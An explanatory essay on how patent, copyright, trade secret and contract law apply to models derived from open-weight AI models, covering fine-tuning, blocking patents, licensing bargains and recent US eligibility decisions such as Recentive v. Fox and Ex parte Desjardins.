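# Patent rights and control over models derived from open-weight AI models

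## Base models, derivatives and the rights attached to them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an answer. A model can have trillions of them. The Chinese developer Moonshot puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have also released open-weight models, and others have built new models from them. Control over these derived models depends partly on law. The original developer may hold patents on techniques inside the model and may want to forbid certain changes, above all the removal of safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Those who change the model may hold patents on what they added. Patent law matters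 more here than for most software because the other rights that usually protect software are poorly suited to weights.

"Open-weight" differs from "open-source" because developers who publish weights mostly keep the training code and data to themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and their licences may restrict use. Release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved, even if a website takes the model down.

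### From release to use

A developer trains a model, called the base model, and publishes its weights, usually through a repository such as Hugging Face. A modifier downloads the base model and changes it to make a derivative model. A host then distributes the model's files or runs the model on its own machines for customers. *Unlocking the Weights*, a briefing for companies by the law firm Cooley, calls hosts that run models "managed inference providers". Finally, a deployer puts the model to use, for example in a bank's customer service.

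One company can fill several of these roles. Moonshot can still sell access to models whose weights it has given away, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A company that runs a model in-house is both deployer and host, and Cooley warns that it takes on the access controls, monitoring and content safeguards that a hosted service might have supplied.

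### Ways of deriving a model

The most common change is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on new data. For example, researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change, and the modifier ends up with a complete new file as large as the original.

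A modifier can use less computation by freezing the base model and training a small add-on, called an adapter. In the most popular version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the add-on is a correction to the model's large tables of weights. For example, a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The modifier trains two smaller tables, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), so that the model computes with W + BA. Together B and A hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. The modifier can publish them alone, in a file that contains no part of the base model and does nothing without it.

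Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. The merged model derives from several models, which may have different licences. Compression shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely or by deleting weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size.

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) found that of 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed access to weights, 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% compressed one and about 8% combined models. Commercial practice may differ, since the sample includes only published research.

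Training a new model on another model's outputs, usually called distillation, is a different case. The "student" learns to imitate the "teacher's" answers without its maker needing access to the teacher's weights, so distillation also works on closed models. The maker copies behaviour that any user can observe, which changes the legal claims available. The law firm Steptoe describes a suit in which the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a rival of putting over 600 tailored questions to its system to build a close imitation. OpenEvidence sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but did not bring a trade secret claim, perhaps because anyone who asked could see the answers.

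The label "distilled" can mislead. DeepSeek made its "distilled" models by training other companies' base models on the outputs of its own, so they are full derivatives of those base models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the base models' licences apply to them alongside DeepSeek's own.

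### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the weights. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot cut hacking data from the model's training data before it released the weights. Other safeguards are separate programs that screen the user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user.

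Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the safeguards trained into it, but not the filters the developer runs around it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that companies may have to add safeguards to match the protections on OpenAI's hosted service. The same weights can therefore reach the public with quite different protections. Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) tested an earlier Moonshot model both on the developer's own service, with its filter active, and on a third-party host that ran the official weights without that filter. A developer can also publish a filter, as OpenAI did with the model gpt-oss-safeguard, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves others to decide whether and how to use the model's conclusions.

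People who modify a model can train away a learned refusal, often with little effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, rates the filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. The type of safeguard removed matters legally. Removing a refusal from the weights creates a derivative model, but running the model without an external filter leaves the model unchanged, so a rule against modification would not cover it.

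### Trade secret, contract and copyright

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Model weights can qualify, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners. The owner can enforce the right against people who obtain the secret improperly or betray a confidence, but not against those who develop the same thing independently or work it out by reverse engineering. Publishing the weights ends their secrecy, though the training data and training recipe can stay secret if the developer does not release them.

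A contract protects whatever the parties agree on, but it binds only them. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must first click to accept Meta's terms. But Henderson and Lemley (2024) observe in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that people regularly re-upload models with the terms altered or missing. Someone who downloads one of these copies may have agreed to nothing, so the developer's contractual control weakens as copies spread.

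Copyright protects original expression, such as a novel or the text of a computer program, against copying. It binds even people who never agreed to it, but it does not stop someone from independently writing the same thing. Publishing a work does not end the protection. If copyright protected weights, a developer could attach conditions to the permission to copy them, and anyone who copied them in breach of those conditions would infringe. Open-source software licences work this way, and developers have borrowed them for models. Whether they work the same way for models depends on whether copyright protects weights, which is still unsettled.

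### Whether copyright covers weights

As of mid-2026, no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights, and Chambers considers it unlikely that they qualify. One objection is that US law requires a human author. The Copyright Office looks for a person who had creative control and actually formed the expressive elements. Henderson and Lemley argue that training fails this test because engineers choose the data and the method, while an automated process sets the billions of values. They add that weights are functional. The Copyright Act excludes processes, systems and methods of operation, and weights exist to make a model operate. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, quoted in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, says a weights file is basically data and contains no copyrightable work.

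The best precedent for copyright in weights is object code, the binary code that a computer executes. People cannot read it either, yet US courts treat copying it as infringement, and those who take a model copy the whole file verbatim. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is compiled from source code written by a programmer, whereas weights have no human-written original. A second argument relies on the trainer's choice of data, algorithms and settings. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether those choices amount to authorship, and considers specialised fine-tuning data more likely than general training data to be protected as a collection. A modifier with a hand-picked data set might then have a better claim than a developer who scraped the web, although copyright in a data set need not extend to weights trained on it.

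The objection that model weights are functional looks harder to meet than the objection that they lack a human author. A court could accept the engineers as authors and still find that the file is only a working mechanism, which copyright does not protect. Developers have not pressed their copyright claims. Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites that carried Llama, then gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the requests.

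A separate dispute is whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds no answer in the US statute. If weights do contain copies, novelists and newspapers would have rights, and developers have spent years in court arguing that weights do not.

The result might differ in the European Union, which has a separate right in databases. The right lasts 15 years and belongs only to makers based in the EU who invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that weights, as a collection of numbers, could qualify as a database, in which case a developer whose fine-tuned model kept a substantial part of them would need the first developer's permission. The argument is weakest on investment, because the EU's Court of Justice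 counts money spent on gathering existing material but not on creating new material, and training looks much more like creation.

### What a patent gives, and how to read one

A patent protects an invention, such as a machine or a process, that is new and not obvious. It normally lasts twenty years from the application date. It binds everyone in the country that granted it, generally including a competitor who developed the same technique without seeing the patent or the model. Patents therefore matter once a model's weights are public.

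Publishing the weights does not cancel a patent that the developer already holds, since the patent is itself a public document. The licence determines whether people who download the weights may use the patented technique. Publication can, however, jeopardise patent rights in inventions for which nobody has yet filed an application. If the release discloses such an invention, most likely in the accompanying technical paper, US law gives the inventor one year to file, while European law generally requires filing before the disclosure.

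The scope of a patent lies in its claims, the numbered sentences at the end that define what others may not make, use or sell. Here is an invented one:

> A text-generating system comprising (a) a neural network with a layer made up of at least eight sub-networks; (b) a router that sends each word of the input to two of those sub-networks; and (c) a counter that makes the router less likely to pick a sub-network it has recently overused.

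Each lettered part is an element, and a product falls under the claim only if it has all of them. The claim therefore covers a base model with sixteen sub-networks, a router that picks two, and the counter. If a modifier fine-tunes that model on legal texts, the claim also covers the derivative, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights but keeps its parts. Adding a module for images would not avoid the claim, because "comprising" means "including at least". But a compressed version with only six sub-networks lacks element (a), and a version without the counter lacks element (c), so neither falls under the words of the claim. A US court can still find infringement under the doctrine of equivalents if the modifier has replaced the missing element with something only insubstantially different.

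A US patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from the invention, but not the right to use it. If a modifier patents a better counter for the system above, the modifier can stop everyone else, including the developer, from using that counter. But a system with the better counter still has elements (a), (b) and (c), so the modifier cannot run it without the developer's permission. Lawyers call two patents in this position blocking patents.

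## How a blocking patent divides rights between an inventor and an improver

When two patents block each other, each owner can stop the other from making, using or selling the improved product. Merges and Nelson (1990), in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope*, call the narrower patent "subservient", but its owner has as much power to block that product as the owner of the broader patent.

### What each owner can block

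Suppose the developer applied in 2024 for a patent with the hypothetical claim used earlier, to a system with (a) sub-networks, (b) a router and (c) a counter. In 2027 a modifier invents a counter that forecasts which sub-networks the coming words will need, and applies for a patent on a system with (a), (b), (c) and (d) the forecast. The patent office can grant the modifier's patent despite the developer's, because it examines whether the forecasting system is new and not obvious, not whether the modifier may lawfully use it. The modifier's claim is narrower than the developer's because it requires the extra element.

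If both patents run their full twenty years and the two owners never make a deal, the rights to sell are as follows.

| Period | System with the old counter | System with the forecasting counter |
|---|---|---|
| Both patents in force, until 2044 | Developer only | Nobody |
| Modifier's patent alone in force, 2044 to 2047 | Anyone | Modifier only |
| Both patents expired, after 2047 | Anyone | Anyone |

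The situation in the top row could last about fifteen years, far longer than AI models usually stay in use. The usual solution is a cross-licence, in which each owner permits the other to use its patent, and one side often pays the other to make up for a difference in value.

Merges and Nelson give two reasons why an improver is better off with a patent, even one that does not allow its owner to sell the product. First, the improver can stop the original inventor from using the improvement, which gives the improver something to bargain with. Second, if the original inventor sues for lost profits, the improver can argue that many buyers wanted the improvement and would not have bought the original product. If a modifier has no patent, the developer can study the modifier's published code and use the better counter for free.

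Inventors rarely describe their own work as an improvement on someone else's patent, so the two sides may not learn that their patents overlap until a court rules that they do. By then, both have spent money and are in a dispute.

### A bargain that fails

Suppose the developer's base product earns 100 and the improved product would earn 160. The improvement is worth 60, so any payment between 0 and 60 from the developer to the modifier would leave both better off than no deal. With a payment of 30, for example, the developer would keep 130 and the modifier would get 30.

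Before the improved product goes on sale, however, nobody knows that it will earn 160. Suppose the developer thinks the improvement adds 20, while the modifier thinks it adds 80 and asks for half of that, or 40. The developer refuses because it expects the improved product to earn 120, which would leave it with 80 after paying the modifier, less than the 100 it already earns. The most it could pay without expecting a loss is 20. If it also wants half of the gain, it will offer 10, which the modifier sees as an eighth of what the improvement is worth. If neither side moves, the developer goes on earning 100, the modifier earns nothing, and the 60 that the improvement would have added is lost.

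The modifier may refuse the 10 even though it would otherwise get nothing. It may suspect that the developer is understating the value to get a better price, or fear that later customers will ask for the same low rate. Each side has a reason to skew its estimate in its own favor, so even an honest estimate is hard for the other side to believe.

The parties could work around their disagreement by sharing the actual gain. If the modifier receives half of whatever the improved product earns above 100, the developer expects to pay 10 and the modifier expects to receive 40, so both can sign. The payment turns out to be 30. This works only if they can measure the improved product's earnings and agree on what the base product would have earned by itself. Once rival models appear, they can only guess at the second figure.

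The timing of negotiations also matters. *Intellectual Property as a Bargaining Environment* points out that a contract cannot guide past behaviour, so late negotiations reflect what each side has invested in the meantime. Suppose the improvement costs the modifier 35 to develop, which is still worthwhile because it adds 60. If the two sides negotiate only after the modifier has spent the money, an even split of the 60 gives the modifier 30, for a loss of 5. A modifier who expects this will not start. An agreement made beforehand could cover the cost and divide the remaining 25. Modifiers of open-weight models can easily end up negotiating late, because they can download the weights and begin work without contacting the developer.

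Longer chains of improvement make agreement even harder. If another company patents a refinement of the forecasting counter, using the newest version requires permission from the developer, the modifier and that company. If each of the three insists on half of the gain, their demands add up to 150% of it.

### When the derivative is free

Many makers of derivative models give them away. Sharing the earnings then doesn't help, because there are none, and the modifier has no revenue to pay for the developer's permission. Users may value the improved model at 160, but they pay neither party.

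Suppose the free derivative draws customers away from the base product, whose earnings fall from 100 to 70. The developer would need to be paid at least 30 to consent. The users who benefit could easily pay that between them, but there may be thousands of them and nobody is collecting money from them. The deal then fails even if the developer and the modifier agree exactly on what the improvement is worth.

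A free derivative can also help the developer, for instance by bringing new users to its paid hosting service. If the base product's earnings rise to 110, the developer gains by consenting without charge. In that case, granting a standing licence to everyone takes less effort than negotiating with each modifier. Companies that share patents without royalties make a similar calculation.

A modifier who gives the derivative away may also lose the power to block the developer. If the modifier licenses the improvement to everyone without charge, the developer can adopt the better counter, but the modifier still needs the developer's permission.

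### How often owners reach a deal

Merges and Nelson's clearest example of two patents blocking each other comes from early radio. The Marconi company controlled the patent on the diode, a vacuum tube with two elements. Lee De Forest added a third element to make the triode, which could amplify a weak signal. A court held that the diode patent also covered the triode, but De Forest had a patent on the triode itself. Neither side would license the other, and for a time nobody used the triode, although it was a much better device. Other companies held patents on other essential parts of a radio. A new company, RCA, ended the deadlock by acquiring the American rights to Marconi's patents and taking the main patent owners as shareholders. This made triodes available to the industry, but RCA then dominated radio technology for many years, which reduced competition.

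Merges and Nelson describe a similar case in aircraft. The Wright brothers had a broad patent on steering and stabilising an aeroplane, could not agree on a licence with their rival Glenn Curtiss, and ended up in litigation with him. American manufacturers adopted automatic cross-licensing only during the First World War, when the Secretary of the Navy insisted on it.

Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, disputes the standard examples of harm from blocking patents, aircraft and radio. He argues that patent litigation did not discourage aircraft production, that the industry started slowly for reasons unrelated to law, and that the market produced its own solution to the dispute. He also doubts that patents blocked radio. If he is right, much of the historical case against blocking patents fails.

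Cross-licensing has also clearly succeeded in some cases. Texas Instruments held a patent on the integrated circuit and Fairchild held one on the process for making it cheaply. Each needed the other's patent, so they cross-licensed. American car makers set up automatic cross-licensing before 1911. The Heritage Foundation's *New Insights on Bargaining for Patented Technology Licenses* offers some theoretical support, reporting a paper by the economist Daniel Spulber in which bargaining over several inventions reaches an efficient result. Spulber concludes that competition authorities should show restraint towards industries that combine many inventions.

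The legal scholar Edmund Kitch went further and argued that a broad early patent is useful because its owner can coordinate later work and avoid wasteful duplication. Merges and Nelson studied the history of several industries and found no owner of a broad patent who had used tailored licences to coordinate other people's research. They also deny that industries reliably arrive at cross-licensing. Aircraft makers did so only under wartime pressure from the government, and light-bulb makers eventually pooled their technology to run a cartel. *Patents’ “Self-Consistency” Question* models inventors racing one another for patents. In the model, patents on small advances draw only limited effort away from large ones, but there is no such limit on how far those patents can block later inventions that build on the small advances.

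Nobody has a good count of failed negotiations because companies seldom disclose them. The successful ones mostly involved established companies that each held patents the others needed and expected to deal with one another again. Large AI developers are in much the same position. The evidence that owners usually reach a deal is weakest for small teams that have fine-tuned a model and hold one patent or none, and these teams make many of the derivative models.

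### How the law treats small and large improvements

If the inventor and the improver do not agree, the result depends partly on how much the improver has added. *The Economics of Improvement in Intellectual Property Law* (Lemley, 1997) divides improvers into minor, significant and radical.

A minor improver makes a change that is too obvious to patent, such as raising the number of sub-networks from 16 to 20. The new system still falls under the original claim, so the improver infringes and has no patent to offer in exchange for a license. A significant improver, such as the inventor of the forecasting counter, also infringes but obtains a patent on the improvement, so neither patent owner can use the improvement without the other's permission. A radical improver changes the invention so much that a court may find no infringement, even though the new product still matches the words of the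 claim.

US copyright law is harsher on improvers than patent law. A copyright owner has the exclusive right to adapt the work, and anyone who adapts it without permission infringes, however much they add, unless the adaptation is fair use. The statute also denies copyright to any part of the new work that uses the original unlawfully. The original author can therefore stop an unauthorised improver, and may be free to use the improvement without the improver's permission. For example, someone who writes a sequel to another person's novel without permission may have no rights in it.

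Lemley's comparison drew on 50 patent cases and 80 copyright cases from 1853 to 1996, according to Copyright Evidence's catalogue entry *Lemley (1997)*. Lemley proposed that copyright should follow patent law, with "blocking copyrights" for significant improvers and an escape from liability for radical ones. He also saw promise in the idea, then gaining ground in the courts, that a "transformative" use of a work is fair. The Supreme Court narrowed that route in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), holding that a new meaning or message is not enough by itself when the new work serves much the same commercial purpose as the old one.

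If courts decide that copyright covers model weights, these rules will apply to anyone who fine-tunes a model without permission, because fine-tuning starts from a copy of the weights. Someone who trains a similar model from scratch faces more risk from the developer's patents than from its copyright.

### The reverse doctrine of equivalents

Radical improvers can escape liability for infringement under the reverse doctrine of equivalents, which lets a court refuse to find infringement even though the product falls within the words of the patent's claim. The ordinary doctrine of equivalents extends a patent beyond those words.

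The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Westinghouse v. Boyden Power Brake Co.* (1898). Trains of the time braked with compressed air, controlled through a pipe that ran back from the engine. On a long freight train, the rear brakes came on too slowly in an emergency. George Westinghouse patented a device with an extra valve and a separate passage, which in an emergency let air from the pipe straight into the brake cylinder under each car. The device did not work well until Westinghouse added parts under a later patent. George Boyden got the same quick action by fitting a partition with a small opening inside the existing valve. The partition created a pressure difference that pushed air from the pipe through to the brakes.

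Boyden's brake seemed to match the words of at least two of Westinghouse's claims, but the court held that this was not enough to prove infringement. A product does not infringe if its maker has "so far changed the principle of the device" that the claims no longer represent what the patent owner invented. The judges were also impressed that Boyden had solved the problem at once and more simply. Justice Shiras, joined by Justice Brewer, dissented. Shiras thought Westinghouse had opened up the field and deserved a generous reading of the patent, even though later devices worked better.

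The test would be hard to meet for an AI model. Someone who modified a model but kept the sub-networks, the router and the counter would have to show that the modified system worked on a substantially different principle. Ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves all three in place, would fall far short of this.

Robert Merges argued in a 1994 article on blocking patents that the reverse doctrine of equivalents is most useful where bargaining is likely to break down. Two patents and a negotiated deal are a reasonable solution when the original invention supplies half or more of the value. But Merges and Nelson had earlier warned that an owner whose invention supplies very little of the value can still use the veto to take a large part of what the improver created.

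The doctrine can change a negotiation even if no court ever applies it. Suppose the original product has failed and earns nothing, while the improved product would earn 160. If each side can block the improved product and they agree to split the earnings evenly, each gets 80. Now suppose there is an even chance that a court would excuse the improver entirely. If the improver goes to court, it has a half chance of keeping all 160 and a half chance of returning to the split of 80, for an average of 120 before legal costs. The original owner can therefore expect to settle for about 40. Maurer (2013), in *Ideas into Practice*, likewise treats the doctrine as a tool for dividing rewards between successive inventors, and notes the drawback that juries have more facts to decide.

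Whether the doctrine still exists is uncertain. Ernst (2018), in *The Supreme Court Case That the Federal Circuit Overruled*, counted more than thirty published opinions from 1898 to 1982 that found or upheld non-infringement on this ground. In 1982 Congress created the Federal Circuit, which now hears patent appeals from the whole country. It has never upheld such a finding, and in 2002 it called the doctrine an "anachronistic exception, long mentioned but rarely applied". Ernst accuses the court of burying a Supreme Court precedent. His count works out to about one opinion every three years, so "rarely applied" is roughly accurate, but courts did use the doctrine before 1982.

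The question came up again in the Federal Circuit's *Steuben Foods, Inc. v. Shibuya Hoppmann Corporation* (2025). Steuben had patents on machines that fill bottles under sterile conditions, and a jury awarded it about $38 million for infringement of three of them. One claim required a valve that moved between two sterile regions. The trial judge threw out the verdict on that claim, reasoning that Shibuya's machine worked on a different principle. Steuben's design sterilised the valve stem inside the second region, whereas Shibuya's used a flexible barrier to keep contamination out.

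On appeal, Steuben argued that the Patent Act of 1952 had abolished the defence. The Act defines infringement "except as otherwise provided" in its own text, and nothing in the text provides for this exception. Steuben said that anyone who thinks a claim is too broad should challenge its validity under the Act's rules on what a patent must disclose. Shibuya cited the Supreme Court's 1961 statement that the Act left the case law on direct infringement intact. The Federal Circuit found Steuben's arguments "compelling" but did not decide whether the defence had survived the Act. It restored the jury's verdict on that claim because the jury was entitled to believe the evidence of Steuben's expert.

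A modifier accused of infringement can still plead the reverse doctrine of equivalents, but would be unwise to rely on it. Challenging the patent's validity is more promising. Merges and Nelson describe how Thomas Edison successfully challenged a patent on light-bulb filaments in 1895. Its owners had found that carbonised paper worked, but had claimed all carbonised fibrous and textile materials, most of which do not. The Supreme Court held the claim invalid because others would have to run their own experiments to find out which materials to use. A developer who claims every way of routing words between sub-networks, but explains only one, risks the same result. A successful challenge invalidates the claim for everyone, while the reverse doctrine would excuse only one product.

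### Injunctions and compulsory licences

A patent blocks a product most effectively when the patent owner can get an injunction, a court order to stop making or selling the product. *Patent Hold-Up and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007) shows that the threat of an injunction can push royalties well above the value of the patented technology, especially when a weak patent covers a minor feature. Suppose a product earns 120 a year, 2 of which comes from a patented feature. If an injunction would stop sales for a month while engineers removed the feature, the seller would lose 10, so it could rationally pay up to five times what the feature earns in a year to avoid the injunction.

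In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court made patent injunctions harder to get. The Federal Circuit had been granting them almost automatically once a patent owner proved infringement. The Supreme Court ruled that the owner must also show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not adequately compensate it, that the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. It also rejected a rule that would always deny an injunction to an owner who licenses a patent but makes no product.

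This affects the bargain over the forecasting counter. Suppose the developer adopts the counter without a deal and the modifier sues. If the court refuses an injunction and sets a royalty of 25, the developer keeps 135 of the 160, the improved product stays on the market, and the modifier can no longer hold out for 40. By the time of the trial, the court may have sales figures that the two sides lacked when they negotiated, though it has no special insight into what the improvement is worth.

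The test favours owners who compete with the infringer, because the loss of customers and market position is hard to value in money. A developer that sells access to its own model could make that argument against a host that sells access to a derivative. A developer that already lets everyone use the same patented technique for free would find the argument much harder to make.

Other countries can go further and order the owner of the earlier patent to grant a licence. Article 31(l) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, permits this where someone cannot use a later patent without infringing an earlier one. The later invention must be an important technical advance of considerable economic significance compared with the earlier one. The owner of the earlier patent is entitled to a cross-licence on reasonable terms, and the improver can transfer the licence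 only together with the later patent. Article 31 also normally requires the improver to try to negotiate a licence first and to pay adequate remuneration.

Article 31(l) allows but does not require countries to provide for such licences. German and Chinese law both provide for them. The United States has no general equivalent, and Merges and Nelson observed in 1990 that its patent community had repeatedly rejected compulsory licensing.

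A licence of this kind would let both the developer and the modifier sell the improved system. Competition between them might reduce their combined earnings below 160, to the benefit of their customers. But each licence covers only one country's patents. A modifier with a German licence would still need the developer's permission to sell in the United States, which is a problem for a model that people download from all over the world. The modifier must also hold a patent, so someone who has greatly improved a model in a way that patent law does not protect cannot apply.

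## What can be patented in a base model and in a modification of it

Two patents can block each other only if both are valid, and much of what people do to AI models does not qualify for a patent. In the United States, an invention must be eligible, meaning that it is a kind of thing patents may cover. It must also be new and not obvious to a skilled engineer who knows everything already public. Base models and derivative models both contain things that can pass these tests, but the weights almost certainly cannot.

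### What a claim can cover

Most patent claims on AI models fall into one of these groups.

| Subject of the claim | Example | Can outsiders see it in a released model? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers in which each word of the input draws on the other words | Yes, in the published code and settings |
| Training method | A new way of ordering the training data | Rarely, unless the developer describes it |
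| Way of running the model | A small model drafts several words ahead and the large model checks them | No, it sits in the software of whoever runs the model |
| Safeguard | A filter that reads an answer as it forms and cuts it off | Only if the developer publishes the filter |
| Fine-tuning method | Low-rank adaptation | Sometimes, from the shape of the adapter file |

Claims from every row can cover the same model and belong to different owners. Whether someone infringes a claim depends on whether they train, host or run the model.

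The last column helps explain what developers choose to patent. Releasing the weights reveals the architecture, so a developer needs a patent to stop others from using it, but the training recipe can stay secret. Frank DeCosta of the law firm Finnegan says in Westlaw Today's *What the 'GenAI Boom' Means for Patents* (2026) that clients increasingly prefer secrecy for AI inventions. Patent offices publish an application after 18 months even if they later refuse it, and the technique may be obsolete by the time they grant a patent. Even so, the World Intellectual Property Organization found that published patent filings on generative AI rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to about 37,000 in 2025, though many of these will never become patents.

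### Why a list of weights is a poor candidate

The US patent statute allows patents on processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. A list of numbers is none of these. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the patent office's internal tribunal, quoted the Federal Circuit's statement that data without physical form is "simply information".

A lawyer could try to claim a disk that stores the weights, since a disk is a manufactured article. US courts usually ignore what is written on an object when they judge whether the object is new, unless the writing and the object work together. Weights direct a computer, so they might meet this exception, but the patent would give little protection. The claim would list billions of exact values, and someone could avoid infringing it by fine-tuning the model for a few minutes.

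A broader claim, to any set of weights that reaches a certain score on a test, would be harder to avoid. But it would also cover models that the applicant had never made and could not explain how to make. The light-bulb filament patent that Edison defeated had the same problem.

### The test for abstract ideas

The US Supreme Court does not allow patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena or abstract ideas, because everyone needs them for further work. Its main decision on software is *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), which concerned patents on using a computer as a go-between in financial trades, so that neither side paid unless the other could. The court asked whether the claims were directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether they added an "inventive concept" that made them eligible for a patent. It found that using a go-between is an old idea and that running it on an ordinary computer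 did not add an inventive concept.

AI models fit this test poorly because training is entirely mathematical. In software cases, judges often ask whether the claim focuses on a specific improvement in what computers can do or merely uses computers as a tool. In 2016, the Federal Circuit upheld claims to a new kind of database table in *Enfish v. Microsoft* and to automatic lip-synchronisation for animated characters in *McRO v. Bandai Namco*. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* explains that the *McRO* claims survived because they set out particular rules linking sounds and timing to face shapes, and animators had not worked that way before.

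### Recentive v. Fox: ordinary machine learning in a new setting

Recentive Analytics owned four patents on planning for broadcasters. According to IP Update's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp. et al*, they dealt with scheduling live events and "network maps", which determine what each channel shows in each region at a given time. The claimed methods trained a model on data about events and audiences and updated the schedule or map as conditions changed. Recentive sued Fox, a trial court dismissed the case, and the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal in April 2025.

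Recentive relied on having applied machine learning to this field and on the way its models kept retraining, but did not claim a new kind of machine learning. The judges answered that repeated training is "incident to the very nature of machine learning", and that doing a human task faster does not make a method eligible. Crouch (2025) reports in *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas* that they ruled out only patents that apply generic machine learning to new data without disclosing an improvement to the models.

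Recentive's lawyer had told the judges that the company did not claim a new algorithm because the court might treat a claim to "improving the mathematical algorithm or making machine learning better" as an attempt to patent mathematics. On this view, a new algorithm is rejected as abstract, just as an ordinary one is rejected as generic. The ruling did not settle whether he was right about new algorithms. The Supreme Court declined Recentive's petition for review in December 2025, as IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) reported.

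### Ex parte Desjardins: a better way to retrain

A neural network that learns one task and then another often loses the earlier skill. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind applied for a patent on a remedy, naming Guillaume Desjardins first among six inventors. Its main claim covers a method with these steps:

1. Take a model already trained on one task, and estimate how important each weight is to that task. The estimate comes from an approximate probability distribution over the values the weight could have, given the training data for that task.
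2. Obtain training data for a different task.
3. Train the same weights on the new data, with a penalty term that depends on how important each weight was to the earlier task.

The claim does not prescribe a formula for the penalty. In the version that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, training in essence minimises

loss on the new task + λ × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the earlier task, wᵢ is its value now, Fᵢ is its importance, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. Suppose λ is 1 and one weight has an importance of 50 while another has 0.1. Moving the important weight by 0.5 adds 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 to the total that training tries to reduce. Moving the other weight by the same amount adds only 0.025. Training on the new task therefore mostly changes weights that the old task hardly used.

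This is close to an improvement patent on fine-tuning. The claim starts from a finished model, as a modifier does, and covers a better way to continue training it. If someone else held a patent on the model's architecture, neither owner could use the method on that model without a licence from the other. A modifier of an open-weight model might find the method hard to apply as claimed, because the importance estimate depends on the original training data, which developers usually withhold. If the modifier used other data instead, lawyers could argue over whether the claim still covered the result.

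The examiner had rejected the claims only as obvious. On appeal, the board agreed and added its own eligibility objection, that the method was a mathematical algorithm run on generic computers. It refused to reconsider in July 2025, relying on *Recentive*. A review panel led by the office's new director, John Squires, then took up the case on its own initiative, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026). In September 2025, the panel threw out the eligibility objection.

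The panel accepted that the claim contained mathematics but found that the method improved how the model itself works, because one model could learn successive tasks while keeping old skills, with less storage and a simpler system. Squires wrote that excluding AI inventions as a category "jeopardizes America's leadership in this critical emerging technology". In November the office made the decision precedential, so its examiners and judges must follow it. Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, then told examiners how to apply it. The application must explain the improvement in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise it, not just assert that the model works better, and the claim must include the steps that produce the improvement.

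DeepMind won on eligibility but did not get a patent on these claims. Foley & Lardner's *From Abstract to Applied* notes that the panel did not review the finding that the claims were obvious. The examiner had assembled the method from five earlier documents, including a paper from 2000 on avoiding catastrophic forgetting and one from 2013 on penalty functions. The board reasoned that an engineer would combine them to reduce a model's error, but this reasoning is weak because it would justify combining almost any two papers on machine learning.

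One of the three judges, John Horvath, would have reversed the obviousness rejection. His colleagues had read the claim's "parameters", a word engineers normally use for a model's weights, broadly enough to include facts fed into a model, such as details from a user's profile. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the board later said this broad reading no longer mattered, because another of the five documents described a probability distribution over the weights themselves.

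### What courts did in 2026

Squires can bind the patent office but not the courts, and the Federal Circuit has continued to follow *Recentive*. In *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), the university had patented a way of answering questions typed in ordinary language by drawing on stored records of past cases. It argued that nobody had used this technique, case-based reasoning, in language processing before. The Federal Circuit found the claims ineligible and replied that being first concerns novelty, which is a separate requirement from eligibility.

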